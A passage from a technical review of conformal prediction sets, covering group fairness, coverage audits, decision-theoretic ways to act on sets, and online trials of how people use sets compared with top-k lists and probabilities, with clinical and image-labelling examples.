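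Calibrating separately for each group makes the sets larger for groups that were poorly covered. Bellotti and Zhao tested this on photographs of skin lesions. For men over 70 with benign keratosis, a harmless growth, standard sets covered the correct diagnosis at well below the target rate. Separate calibration brought coverage close to the target but made the sets larger.

Even when coverage is guaranteed for each group, it can vary within a group. In *Tilted Mondrian*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) calibrated separately for women and men on a task of predicting occupations from biographies, with a 90% target. In the occupation with the largest gap, coverage for the two sexes still differed by 16.1 percentage points. They then raised the scores of the better-covered sex in each occupation, lowered those of the other, and recalibrated by sex. This cut the largest gap to 9.0 points and added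 only 0.012 labels to the average set.

### The experiment on equal coverage

Researchers had widely treated equal coverage across protected groups as the standard of fairness for prediction sets. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested whether equal coverage leads to equally good decisions. They suspected it would not, because raising coverage for a group on which the model is less accurate requires adding labels to that group's sets, and longer sets had helped people less in an earlier study.

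They ran preregistered randomized trials with 600 people recruited online, 200 for each of three tasks:

- Choosing among 20 occupations for a person in a photograph shown for one second. The groups were four categories of perceived age: younger (under 25), middle, older (over 65) and unknown.
- Choosing among 10 occupations for the subject of a short biography, grouped by gender.
- Choosing among eight emotions in a recording of an actor's voice, grouped by gender.

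In each task, 50 people got no help and another 150 got prediction sets, 50 for each of three kinds. All three kinds aimed at 90% coverage. Marginal sets used one cut-off for everybody, and conditional sets used one per group. Average-k sets are not conformal. They keep the average set size at a chosen value, which the researchers tuned until coverage reached 90%. After 20 practice trials, everyone answered 50 questions, saw the correct answer after each, and earned a small bonus for being right.

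The outcome was how much the sets helped with each group's cases. For the younger people in the photographs, conditional sets raised the odds of a correct answer by 37% compared with no help, an odds ratio of 1.37. For the older people, the odds ratio was 0.91. Dividing the largest odds ratio by the smallest gives 1.51, where 1 would mean that every group benefited equally. The statistical model accounted for repeated answers by the same person and for the difficulty of each case.

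| Task | Sets | Largest coverage gap between groups (points) | Largest gap in average set size (labels) | Largest ratio of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Average-k | 5.8 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| | Marginal | 11.4 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| | Conditional | 2.6 | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Biographies | Average-k | 3.3 | 0.01 | 1.34 |
| | Marginal | 2.7 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| | Conditional | 0.0 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| Voices | Average-k | 2.8 | 0.12 | 1.02 |
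| | Marginal | 3.9 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| | Conditional | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.28 |

In all three tasks, conditional sets, which equalize coverage across groups, helped the groups less equally than marginal sets did. In the voice task, marginal sets helped about equally with women's and men's recordings (odds ratios of 1.34 and 1.36), while conditional sets helped more with women's (1.43) than with men's (1.12). Across the experiments, differences in benefit tracked differences in set size and in how often a group got a singleton (a set with one label), but not differences in coverage. Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend equalizing set size or the frequency of singletons across groups.

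### How far the result generalizes

The direction is consistent, but the numbers for individual groups are unreliable. Only 91 of the 1,400 test photographs showed older people, so each participant saw about three of them, giving roughly 160 answers per type of set. The odds ratios for the older and unknown groups, both 0.91, were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that conditional sets harmed anyone. The ratio of benefit is descriptive, and with four groups, chance alone tends to push the largest ratio above 1.

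The recommendation to equalize set size has weaker support than the warning. No participant saw sets designed to be equal in size, so the evidence for them is a correlation across nine combinations of task and method. One combination goes against that correlation. Average-k sets for biographies differed by only 0.01 labels between women and men, yet the benefit was as unequal as with conditional sets. Equalizing size would also usually make sets miss the correct label more often in the harder group.

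*Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, replaced the human participants with language models. Conditional sets again produced less equal benefit on all three datasets, though the effect sizes matched the human results poorly. With voices, the ratio rose from 1.11 to 1.79 for the language model and from 1.01 to 1.28 for people. The team then compared five conformal methods on four datasets. On every dataset, benefit tended to be more equal under methods with smaller gaps in set size and less equal under methods with smaller gaps in coverage. The team favours calibrating by clusters of similarly difficult labels, without using the protected group. These results support the original finding, but they are not an independent replication with people.

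Whether equal coverage is a good goal depends on who uses the sets. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) contrasts two simulated users. An expert verifier recognizes the true label whenever it is in the set, so accuracy equals coverage regardless of the set's length. A random guesser picks any label from the set. Suppose a hard group could get either three labels with 90% coverage or two labels with 80%. The verifier would do better with the longer sets (90% correct versus 80%), but the guesser would do better with the shorter ones (40% versus 30%). Online participants who see a photograph for a second are probably closer to the guesser than a dermatologist is. For specialists with time to examine each option, equal coverage may be a better goal than these trials suggest, but finding out would require measuring their decisions.

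### When new cases differ from the old ones

All of these guarantees assume that new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. If they aren't, coverage has no guaranteed minimum. A change of camera, a new referral policy, an ageing population or people changing their behaviour in response to the AI can all break this assumption.

Coverage can fall even if the model works just as well as before on each kind of patient. Suppose coverage stays at 98% for easy cases and 83% for hard ones, but hard cases rise from 20% to 50% of patients. Overall coverage then drops from 95% to 90.5%. Separate cut-offs for easy and hard cases would protect against a change in the mix, but not against a new camera that makes every photograph harder to read.

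Coverage sometimes falls only moderately when new data differ from the calibration data. Jessica Hullman reports in a blog post that, in her laboratory's experiment with corrupted images, sets built for 95% coverage still contained the correct label for more than 80% of the images, although the model's top answer was right for only 43%. That result is for one model and the alterations her team chose. Some methods reweight the calibration data when the designer knows how the population has changed. Others adjust the cut-off after each outcome, so they are of little use when outcomes take years to arrive.

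### The audit

Since the guarantee is an average and can lapse, whoever deploys the system has to measure coverage in use. This needs cases with established true labels that played no part in training, tuning or calibration. For each one, the deployer records the set exactly as the user saw it, the true label, the relevant groups and the date. The deployer then calculates coverage overall and within each of these divisions:

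| Divide the cases by | Warning signs |
|---|---|
| Set size | Singletons miss more often than the target allows; empty sets are frequent |
| True label | The sets often leave out a rare or dangerous label |
| Group, and combinations of groups | Coverage is well below the target, or sets are much longer than for others |
| Time | Coverage declines from month to month, or average set size changes suddenly |

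Singletons deserve particular attention because a user has no alternative in view when one is wrong.

Every coverage figure needs a confidence interval. If the sets cover 43 of 50 older patients, coverage is 86%, but the 95% interval (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) runs from 74% to 93%, so true coverage could meet a 90% target or fall well below it. If they cover 430 of 500, the interval is 83% to 89%, and the shortfall is hard to dismiss as chance. A deployer who checks 20 groups should expect about one interval to miss the true coverage by chance, so it makes sense to recheck a group with low coverage on fresh cases before changing anything. With 1,000 calibration cases, overall coverage of 89% against a 90% target is ordinary variation.

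The choice of cases can also make an audit misleading. If the clinic only confirms diagnoses by biopsy when a doctor is worried, the audit measures coverage only among the patients who worried a doctor. Comparisons of set size can mislead in a different way, which Gao and colleagues examine. One group can get smaller sets than another overall because more of its members are easy cases, even though its sets are larger at every level of difficulty. The deployer should therefore compare similar cases as well as whole groups.

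When outcomes arrive late, Bellotti and Zhao suggest monitoring set size by group, because it is available immediately. However, sets can stay small when a model is confidently wrong about unfamiliar cases. They also describe statistical tests that track the conformal p-values as cases come in and raise an alarm when the data no longer look exchangeable. A programming error can also cause poor coverage, so it is worth ruling out before recalibrating on recent cases.

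A coverage audit does not measure whether the sets help decision-makers, so the deployer should also compare the accuracy of their final decisions in each group, with and without the sets.

### Wording for the user

A label such as "90% confidence" beside a list invites the misreading. An accurate message for the clinic, with invented audit figures, might be:

> In our last check, lists like this one included the correct diagnosis for an average of 90 of every 100 patients. The other 10 lists left it out, and we cannot tell in advance which lists will. Among patients over 75, the lists included the correct diagnosis for 82 of every 100.

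The message includes a measured frequency, the group of patients it comes from, and the group known to have low coverage. It does not state that this patient has a 90% chance of having one of the listed diseases.

The work described here offers little evidence on how users understand such statements. Hullman and colleagues suggest that doctors may find the idea of coverage familiar. Cresswell and colleagues displayed the expected coverage beside every set but did not report what participants took it to mean. Their participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn from experience how far to trust the sets, which a doctor who waits months for an outcome cannot do.

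A deployer can test the wording by asking users how many of the next 100 lists will omit the diagnosis, then asking the same about lists for 100 patients over 75. A user who answers "10" both times has not understood the last sentence of the wording.

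## How a person can turn a set into a decision

Patient 2's list contains eczema, psoriasis and skin cancer. Suppose the doctor must choose between home care and referral to a specialist. Home care has a loss of 0 if the rash is harmless and 5 if it is skin cancer, because treatment then starts late. Referral always has a loss of 2, which covers the fee, the wait and the worry. The list doesn't specify how to choose between them, so the right choice depends on how the doctor interprets it.

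### What a list is worth to an ideal decider

Hullman and colleagues analyse such choices with statistical decision theory, which breaks a decision into four parts. The state is the unknown fact that matters, here the true label. The actions are the person's options. A loss function L(a, s) measures how bad action a is when the state is s. The signal is whatever the person sees before choosing, such as a list or a row of probabilities.

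An ideal decider knows how often each signal v occurs together with each state s, written p(v, s). After seeing a signal, this decider uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each state, p(s | v) = p(v, s) / p(v), and takes the action with the lowest expected loss. Nobody who relies only on the same signal can do better on average. The value of a signal is how much it reduces the ideal decider's expected loss, compared with choosing one action to take in every case.

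Take 100 invented patients, of whom 20 have skin cancer, and let the signal be whether the list includes skin cancer:

| | Patients | With skin cancer | Best action | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 100 | 20 | home care | 100 |
| Skin cancer on the list | 30 | 18 | referral | 60 |
| Skin cancer not on the list | 70 | 2 | home care | 10 |

The signal cuts the total loss from 100 to 70, or by 0.30 per patient. A real doctor can gain at most this much from the same information.

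The full row of scores would be at least as useful as the set. If the scores are calibrated, the ideal decider can use them to pick out the patients among the 30 who resemble patient 2, whose 21% chance of skin cancer is too low to justify referral.

Many studies of AI advice measure how often people's final answers were right. Hullman and colleagues object that this confuses good decisions with lucky ones. A doctor may correctly judge from a photograph that melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, is the most likely diagnosis, but the patient may turn out to have psoriasis. Researchers would then score the doctor's answer as wrong, even though the doctor made the best use of the available information. Luck largely cancels out over many cases, so this objection matters most for single decisions and small studies.

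Their other objection is that accuracy counts all mistakes equally, which more data doesn't change. With the clinic's costs, referral is worthwhile when the chance of skin cancer exceeds 2/5, or 40%. Of 100 patients with a 45% chance, 55 won't have it, so sending everybody home is more accurate than referring them all. But sending them home would cost 225, and referring them would cost 200.

### Five ways to read a list

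Hullman and colleagues describe two versions of the ideal decider, which serves as a benchmark. The first knows exactly how photographs relate to diagnoses. A prediction set adds nothing for this decider, so showing people sets makes sense only if they know less than it does about that relationship. The second knows only how sets relate to diagnoses, as if it had studied the set and the true diagnosis for every calibration case. A person might learn this from experience when there are four diagnoses, and so 16 possible sets, but 20 diagnoses allow over a million sets, most of which would never appear in the data. The second decider also ignores the photograph, which is a strange assumption about a doctor responsible for the diagnosis.

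A more realistic strategy is to use the set to check one's own answer. Hullman and colleagues describe a person who divides a probability of 1 − α among the labels in the set, in proportion to how likely each seemed beforehand, and divides the remaining α among the other labels in the same way. In their example, the prior probabilities are 1/2 for A, 1/3 for B and 1/6 for C, and the person sees the set {B, C} with an error rate (α) of 5%. B seemed twice as likely as C, so B gets two thirds of 0.95, or 0.633, and C gets 0.317. (The paper labels both figures B, but the smaller one belongs to C.) A falls from 0.50 to 0.05, so the person switches from A to B.

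This arithmetic assumes that the sets come from a partition, meaning a fixed division of the labels into groups that don't overlap. If {A} and {B, C} were the only possible lists, {B, C} would mean "B or C" and nothing more, so the person would have no reason to change the odds between them. But conformal sets overlap, and the same label can appear alone in one case and with others in the next. Here are 600 invented cases with the same prior probabilities:

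| True label | Set {A} | Set {B} | Set {B, C} |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (300 cases) | 290 | 0 | 10 |
| B (200 cases) | 10 | 160 | 30 |
| C (100 cases) | 10 | 0 | 90 |

The sets contain the true label in 570 of the 600 cases, so coverage is 95%. But most B cases are easy and get the set {B}, so the true label is usually C when the set is {B, C}. Among the 130 cases with that set, C is correct in 69% and B in 23%. The ideal decider would answer C in these cases, while the person who checks would answer B and be wrong in 77% of them.

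People can also use a set to limit their attention. Examining every one of a thousand labels may take more effort than the right answer is worth. Hullman and colleagues connect this to rational inattention, a model from economics in which people weigh the benefit of information against the mental effort of processing it. A set narrows the options without any effort from the person, who can then concentrate on telling the remaining labels apart. But a person who never looks beyond the set can't notice when the true label is missing from it.

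A cruder strategy is to treat the listed labels as equally likely and ignore the rest. For patient 2, skin cancer then has a probability of 1/3. Home care has an expected cost of 1.67, which is less than 2, so the doctor sends the patient home. Hullman and colleagues include this strategy because people tend to round small probabilities down to zero. They also suggest that the checking and attention-limiting strategies may extend to labels similar to the listed ones. For example, a doctor who sees "eczema" may also consider a contact allergy.

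In the last strategy, the doctor finds the largest loss that any label on the list could produce for each action, then takes the action for which that loss is smallest. For patient 2, the largest loss is 5 for home care and 2 for referral, so the doctor refers. For patient 1, whose list contains only eczema, home care has a loss of 0 and is the better choice.

### When worst-case choice is optimal

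Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, prove that worst-case choice is optimal for a particular kind of risk-averse decider. This decider wants a ceiling c(x) on the loss in each case x. The ceilings may fail, but only in a share α of cases:

P(L(a(X), Y) ≤ c(X)) ≥ 1 − α

Here a(X) is the action taken and Y is the true label. The decider wants the lowest possible average ceiling, subject to this condition. The paper uses utilities instead of losses, so its ceilings are guaranteed minimum utilities, which it calls utility certificates. In finance, the corresponding measure for a single case is value at risk.

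By the theorem, the decider can do no better than to choose, for each set C, the action a that minimizes the largest loss L(a, y) over the labels y in C. This holds under three conditions: the decider knows nothing about the true label except what can be inferred from the sets and their marginal coverage of 1 − α, the error rate α is below 0.5, and the decider judges each strategy by its result in the worst-case population consistent with the coverage guarantee.

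To prove this, suppose the doctor uses some other strategy, and consider a population in which every patient looks like patient 2 and has whichever listed disease is worst for the action the doctor takes. The list always contains the true label, so this population is consistent with the guarantee, and the doctor can't promise a ceiling below the worst listed loss. A doctor who uses worst-case choice can always promise the worst listed loss as a ceiling, and the promise holds whenever the list contains the true label, which happens in at least a fraction 1 − α of cases.

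The proof allows other strategies to do equally well by this criterion, and in the clinic, referring everybody is one of them. If patient 2's type is the worst the clinic can meet, the least favourable population consists entirely of such patients, and referring everybody and worst-case choice both have a ceiling of 2. Worst-case choice is still more attractive because it also gives patient 1 a ceiling of 0.

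The criterion also ignores how bad the outcome is when the loss exceeds the ceiling. Suppose untreated skin cancer had a loss of 500 instead of 5. Patient 1 has a 3% chance of it, so home care would have an expected loss of 15, far more than that of a referral. But a doctor guarding against the worst listed label would still choose home care, because skin cancer isn't on patient 1's list.

Kiyani and colleagues also prove that this kind of decider can do as well with prediction sets as with the full probabilities. Their proof starts from the best possible strategy, which gives each patient an action and a ceiling on the loss. Each patient's set then contains every label for which that action's loss stays within the ceiling. The set contains the true label exactly when the ceiling holds, so the sets have the required coverage, and worst-case choice over them does at least as well as the original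 strategy. The result applies to sets designed for the decider's losses, and these sets may differ from standard ones. If patient 2's best action were home care with a ceiling of 0, the set would be eczema, psoriasis and ringworm. It would have a 79% chance of containing the true label, and other patients' sets would have to make up the shortfall.

In *Certified Decisions*, Andrews and Chen (2025) independently reached a similar result. They study actions that come with an upper bound on loss that holds with probability at least 1 − α. They show that for any such bound, choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss over some confidence set gives a bound at least as good. They also show how these bounds limit average loss. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and a safe fallback has a loss of C, a person who takes the recommended action only when its bound is at most C, and otherwise takes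 the fallback, has an expected loss of at most C + α(1 − C). In the clinic example, dividing all losses by 5 gives referral a loss of 0.4. At α = 0.10, the limit is 0.46, or 2.3 in the original units, which is the doctor's average loss if nine patients in ten each result in a loss of 2 and the tenth in a loss of 5.

This limit holds even if the model's probabilities are wrong, but it isn't very low, since referring everybody gives a loss of 2. Andrews and Chen themselves note that, outside special cases, optimal decisions in classical decision theory rarely depend on the data through confidence sets.

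### Where the set and the probabilities disagree

Choosing by the worst case means referring patient 2. Referral has a loss of 2 for each patient in the table. If the scores are calibrated, home care for patient 2 has an expected loss of 0.21 × 5 = 1.05, so a doctor who minimizes average loss would choose home care. The table also includes the earlier patient who had the same list but a skin cancer score of 0.56.

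| | Worst listed cost of home care | Expected cost of home care | Choice from the set | Choice from the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 0 | 0.15 | home care | home care |
| Patient 2 | 5 | 1.05 | referral | home care |
| Patient 3 | 5 | 2.80 | referral | referral |

Among 100 patients like patient 2, home care leaves 21 cancers untreated for a time, for a total loss of 105. Referral leaves none untreated but has a total loss of 200. A doctor who finds 21 delayed treatments unacceptable may think that a loss of 5 for each is too low. If it were above 9.5, the probabilities would lead to referral too. A doctor can therefore express caution by assigning a greater loss to a bad outcome, while still using the probabilities.

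That argument works only if the probabilities are roughly right. Home care is still the better choice for patient 2 unless the true chance of skin cancer is above 40%, nearly twice the model's estimate. An overconfident neural network could be that far off, and the doctor can't rule that out from a single case.

Kiyani and colleagues used chest X-rays to compare acting on recalibrated probabilities with making a worst-case choice from a prediction set. The possible labels were normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 and lung opacity, and the possible actions were doing nothing, antibiotics, quarantine and further testing. Each combination of label and action had a utility from 0 to 10, taken from a table drawn up with AI assistance. Acting on recalibrated probabilities produced the highest average utility, but it meant doing nothing in more than 60% of COVID-19 cases. Worst-case choice, using sets designed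 for these utilities with α = 0.02, cut that share to below 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%.

Most people would probably accept that trade, although acting on the probabilities was still better on average by the researchers' table, even counting the neglected patients. Preferring the cautious method here amounts to saying that the table understates the harm of untreated COVID-19. The experiment also replaced the decision-maker with a formula, so it doesn't show how doctors would use either kind of advice.

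### The case for probabilities and the case for sets

The main argument for calibrated probabilities is that a person who wants to minimize average loss can do no better than to treat them as true, whatever the losses are. A person given only a prediction set has to fill in the missing probabilities, and the ones they choose depend on which of the strategies above they use.

Probabilities also let a person compare risks of different kinds. A reader of Jessica Hullman's blog post gives the example of two people on probation, here called Ann and Ben. Ann has a 10% chance of committing a violent offence and an 80% chance of committing a non-violent one, while Ben's chances are 20% and 5%. If a violent offence counts as five times as bad as a non-violent one, Ann's total risk is higher, at 1.30 against 1.05. If it counts as ten times as bad, Ben's is higher, at 2.05 against 1.80. A person could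 not make this comparison from only a list of the offences that each might commit.

Probabilities this trustworthy are hard to get when there are many labels. Full calibration requires that, among patients with scores of 0.45, 0.30, 0.21 and 0.04, the four diagnoses occur in those proportions, and that the same holds for every other row of scores the model produces. Even if the model rounded its scores to the nearest 10%, there would be 286 possible rows for four labels, 92,378 for ten and about 20 million for twenty, and each row would need enough patients to check it. The data required grows exponentially with the number of labels, whereas the number of cases needed to calibrate a conformal cut-off doesn't depend on the number of labels.

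A weaker condition may be enough. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) studies decision calibration, which requires the scores to be right on average within each group of cases that lead to the same action. The clinic would check two groups, the patients whose scores lead to home care and those whose scores lead to referral. In each group, the average skin cancer score must match the share of patients who have skin cancer, and the same must hold for the other diagnoses.

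They prove that, under this condition, acting on the scores gives the lowest expected loss in the least favourable population consistent with the guarantee. Expected loss depends linearly on the probabilities, so if the average score in each group is right, the doctor's average loss is the same in every such population. In one of these populations every score is exactly right, and no other rule does better there. Without any calibration guarantee, the best strategy by the same standard is to ignore the scores and take the action whose largest possible loss across all labels is smallest.

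Decision calibration removes much of the argument that calibrated probabilities are unattainable. Unlike prediction sets, it requires the designer to know the available actions and their losses in advance, although one model can satisfy the condition for several users at once. Like coverage, it holds only on average, so Patient 2's score of 0.21 could be far too low as long as other patients' scores in the same group were too high.

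The remaining arguments for sets are mostly about how people respond to them. Somebody who treats "90%" as certain may take a list of three diseases more seriously than a list of probabilities. Hullman and colleagues think that seeing several labels might also encourage people to think more broadly or gather more evidence, even when the coverage guarantee doesn't quite hold. They acknowledge that such benefits are hard to capture in theory. In theory, probabilities are the better choice when there are four diagnoses, known losses for each error and several thousand labelled cases. The case for sets is stronger when there are hundreds of labels, when the designer doesn't know how bad each error would be for the users, or when a user wants a limit on losses that will hold in most cases.

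### When the doctor knows something the model does not

So far, the doctor has had no information beyond the model's output. If that were true in practice, the clinic would have little reason to involve a doctor except for legal liability. Hullman and colleagues cite decades of studies in which statistical predictions were, on average, better than human judgments. Organizations usually keep people involved because they expect those people to know more than the model.

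This private information changes how the doctor should use even a perfectly calibrated probability. Patient 2's score of 0.21 is the chance of skin cancer among patients with similar photographs. Suppose the patient mentions that the patch has changed shape over the past month, and that among patients with such photographs, such a change is three times as common in those with skin cancer as in those without it. By Bayes' rule, the chance of skin cancer rises to 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.79), or 44%. Home care now has an expected cost of 2.22, so the doctor should refer the patient, although the score alone would have led to a different choice.

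The same conversation can make an unlisted disease plausible. If the patient's child has ringworm, and this is ten times as common among patients with ringworm as among those without it, the chance of ringworm rises from 4% to 29%. A doctor who sees the model's scores can revise the 4% directly, while one who sees only the list knows that ringworm's score fell below the cut-off but has to guess by how much. In principle, private information strengthens the case for showing probabilities, provided that people can revise them sensibly.

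Private information also limits the theorem about worst-case choice, which applies to a decision-maker who knows nothing about the label beyond the prediction set. Anyone who has examined the patient knows more, so the theorem better describes an automated system that acts on sets than a doctor who consults one. The coverage guarantee doesn't help here either, because it doesn't guarantee coverage within the subgroup of patients whose patches have recently changed shape.

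Hullman and colleagues describe an ideal remedy, a prediction that combines the doctor's with the model's. It would be calibrated with respect to both, so among patients given the same probability by their doctors, the same probability by the model and a combined probability of 30%, 30% would have the disease. Building it requires records of what doctors predicted before they saw the model's advice, which most clinics don't keep.

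### Sets designed around the user's costs

A designer who knows how people will use a prediction set can build the set to suit that use. Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Directed Conformal Prediction*, give each possible set a penalty and look for sets with a low average penalty that still meet the coverage target. In the simplest version, each label has its own penalty, and a set's penalty is the sum of its labels' penalties. If the model's probabilities were exactly right, the best sets would contain every label whose probability divided by its penalty reached a cut-off. Because the probabilities aren't exactly right, the method computes the cut-off from calibration data, which restores the coverage guarantee.

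"Cost" here means the cost of putting a label on the list, such as the price of the follow-up test, not the cost of leaving out the true label. Suppose a biopsy for skin cancer costs 3, a skin scraping for ringworm costs 0.5, and checking for eczema or psoriasis costs 1. Patient 2's probability-to-cost ratios are then 0.45 for eczema, 0.30 for psoriasis, 0.08 for ringworm and 0.07 for skin cancer. With a cut-off of 0.075, the list would include ringworm and omit skin cancer, although skin cancer is five times as likely. To protect against missed cancers, the designer would have to give skin cancer a low cost or calibrate it separately.

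How hard a set is to act on can also depend on how its labels fit together. A list of five cancers that call for the same biopsy is easier to act on than a list of five unrelated conditions. Cortes-Gomez and colleagues measure this difficulty by counting the disease families in a set, so once a set contains one malignant disease, adding another from the same family doesn't raise the count. One of their methods adds a penalty for difficulty to the APS score and tunes the penalty's weight on separate data. Another, a greedy method, orders the labels to include by weighing each label's probability against the difficulty it would add.

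They tested these methods on 16,577 clinical photographs covering 114 skin conditions, with a target coverage of 90%. For one photograph of squamous cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, the standard set contained nine labels, including benign, malignant and non-tumour conditions, while their methods produced a set of five, all from one malignant family. Across the datasets, their methods had lower decision losses than standard conformal sets, in some cases by 60% to 75%.

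Those are reductions in a loss that the researchers defined, and no doctor used the sets. Coherent lists were not always shorter. On a version of the skin data limited to 49 conditions, the greedy method for disease families produced 677 sets with ten or more labels, compared with 588 for the standard method and 383 for the penalty method. A dermatologist might prefer a long list from one family to a shorter mixed one, but that would need testing.

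For chest X-rays, Kiyani and colleagues used a method that chooses each set to suit a decision-maker who will apply the worst-case strategy. In their tests, these sets led to better results than ordinary conformal sets or those from the greedy method of Cortes-Gomez and colleagues when the decision-maker used that strategy with all of them. But these sets need not be nested. Lowering the error rate can remove a label as well as add one, so a doctor could no longer infer the model's ranking by comparing sets at several error rates.

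Both approaches require someone to specify how bad each mistake would be, and a list tailored to one user can mislead another. A nurse deciding who needs an urgent appointment and a pharmacist choosing a cream would judge the same mistake differently, so they would need different lists for the same photograph. Hullman and colleagues note that these methods take such judgments as given, although in many fields nobody has worked out how to elicit them from decision-makers.

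## What happened when people were shown prediction sets

How much a list of diagnoses helps depends on how people read it, and decision theory only describes readers who follow a fixed rule. Two large online trials from 2024 gave people prediction sets as advice they could ignore. In one, conformal sets helped more than sets of a fixed size. In the other, conformal sets helped with hard photographs, but simpler displays worked as well or better for easy ones.

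### Conformal sets against lists of three labels

Cresswell and colleagues wanted to know whether people benefit only from seeing alternatives, or also from a list whose length varies with the model's uncertainty. They randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks and one of three kinds of help, with 50 people in each combination. The help was nothing, the model's top three labels, or a conformal set from the same model. The tasks and models were:

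- Naming the object in a photograph that stayed on screen for 0.22 seconds, with 20 choices. The model was a version of CLIP from 2021.
- Naming the emotion in a Reddit comment, with 10 choices. The model was RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, with further training on such comments.
- Deciding what a highlighted name in a Wikipedia sentence refers to, such as an athlete or a company, with 20 choices. (The article's main text gives ten, but its appendix lists 20.) The model was a larger RoBERTa, which its developer adapted to this task in 2023.

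After 20 practice trials, each person answered 50 questions, or 100 if the task used photographs. They earned more for correct answers and saw the correct answer after each response. Both groups that received help also saw the coverage rate, in wording such as "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of". This wording treats an average over many lists as the probability that a single list contains the answer.

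The table lists Cohen's d and a p-value for each comparison. Cohen's d is the difference in average accuracy divided by the standard deviation of accuracy among people. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large, in the expected direction, if both kinds of help were equally good.

| Comparison | Photographs | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top three vs no help | d = 0.3, p = 0.1 | d = 0.8, p < 0.001 | d = 0.6, p = 0.003 |
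| Conformal set vs no help | d = 0.8, p < 0.001 | d = 1.0, p < 0.001 | d = 1.0, p < 0.001 |
| Conformal set vs top three | d = 0.5, p = 0.01 | d = 0.4, p = 0.02 | d = 0.7, p < 0.001 |

People did better with conformal sets than with top-three lists in all three tasks. For emotions, average accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with top-three lists. The reported standard errors give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 7.2 percentage points for this difference, so the benefit could be tiny or substantial. The tests were one-sided, and a two-sided test would roughly double the p-value for emotions to 0.04. The fact that conformal sets did better in three separate tasks is stronger evidence than any one of these p-values.

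The researchers departed from their preregistered plan in two ways. They used simpler t-tests instead of an analysis of variance, and they replaced the tweets they had planned to use with the Wikipedia sentences after finding that many of the tweets were not in English. Neither change looks designed to produce a particular result.

Conformal sets did not reliably save time. People who had them were clearly faster only at classifying names (d = 0.9 against each of the other groups). With emotions, people without help were fastest, perhaps because reading a list takes time.

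### Shorter lists and singletons

Conformal sets contained the true label slightly less often than the top-three lists did (91.8% against 94.4% for emotions), so better coverage can't explain their advantage. But they were shorter, with fewer than 2.5 labels on average in every task. People may have done better because they could judge the model's uncertainty from the length of the set, or simply because they had fewer wrong labels to choose from. The study could have helped to separate these explanations by showing a fourth group the top three labels and telling them how many of those labels were in the conformal set. That group would have had information about the model's uncertainty without a shorter list.

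Much of the gain came from cases where the conformal set had only one label. In these cases, the top-three group usually saw the same label with two wrong ones. People without help also did best on these cases, so the same cases tended to be hard for both people and models. People could therefore use the size of a set to decide where to focus their effort, although this also means the model helps least where they most need it.

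Cresswell and colleagues recruited another 150 people for two follow-up experiments. In the first, they used the same model to build longer sets for the emotion task, averaging 2.77 labels instead of 2.49. Accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 59.1% for the shorter sets. People did about equally well in both versions when the sets were the same length, but the longer version produced fewer singletons. This fits the explanation based on singletons, though the 2.2-point difference could be due to chance, and the researchers did not claim it was statistically significant.

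In the second, they replaced the photograph model, whose top answer was right 83.3% of the time, with a weaker one that was right 61.1% of the time. The better model raised accuracy much more for people with conformal sets than for people with top-three lists. With a better model, more conformal sets contain only one answer, while a top-three list stays the same length. Models have improved a great deal since 2021, so repeating the trial with a current one might show a larger advantage for conformal sets.

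A better model would also be more accurate on its own. In the photograph task, people using conformal sets were more accurate than both the model and people without help, a result called complementary performance. In the other two tasks, the model's top answer was more accurate than every group of people. In the emotion task, it was eight points more accurate than people with conformal sets. If accuracy were the only aim, it would be best to use the model alone for these two tasks.

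The comparison in the emotion task may be unfair to people. The true label was an annotator's opinion, which depends on labeling conventions in a way that a biopsy result doesn't. The model had trained on comments from the same collection, so it could learn how those annotators distinguished "approval" from "admiration".

Even in the photograph task, the model did some harm that the averages don't show. It was often wrong about bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and cellphones, and tended to make people less accurate on them than those without help. The model was more accurate than people alone on backpacks, books and candles, and people who had its sets sometimes did better than either.

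### A thousand labels and damaged photographs

Zhang and colleagues gave people the harder task of labelling photographs with one of 1,000 classes. They recruited 600 people and analysed data from 599, with about 150 for each display. Each person labelled 16 photographs and earned 25 cents for each correct answer. Four photographs were ordinary, and the other 12 had heavy blur or artificial snow or frost. The model was a Wide ResNet, a type of image classifier introduced in 2016.

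One group saw no predictions, and the other groups each saw either the top answer, the top ten labels or a conformal set with a target coverage of 95%. The set listed its labels in order of the model's confidence, but without the softmax scores that the other two displays included. People could point at any label to see an example photograph, and every group could search the full list of classes.

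| Photographs | No advice | Top answer | Top ten | Conformal set | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53% | 74% | 76% | 73% | 73% |
| Damaged | 38% | 59% | 59% | 63% | 52% |

All three displays helped a lot, and the differences between them were small. With ordinary photographs, people who had conformal sets were exactly as accurate as the model. With damaged photographs, people with any of the three displays did better than the model alone or people without a display.

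The researchers also grouped the photographs by whether they were easy or hard for the model, and by whether their conformal sets were shorter or longer. The next table gives people's accuracy for some of these groups and, in brackets, the share of displays that contained the true label.

| Photographs | Average set length | Top answer | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, shorter sets | 8 | 55.6% (40%) | 64.5% (100%) | 74.2% (90%) |
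| Damaged, easy | 17 | 89.6% (100%) | 85.7% (100%) | 79.5% (100%) |
| Damaged, hard, shorter sets | 30 | 16.9% (0%) | 36.3% (60%) | 45.1% (90%) |
| Damaged, hard, longer sets | 91 | 40.9% (10%) | 30.1% (20%) | 51.1% (90%) |

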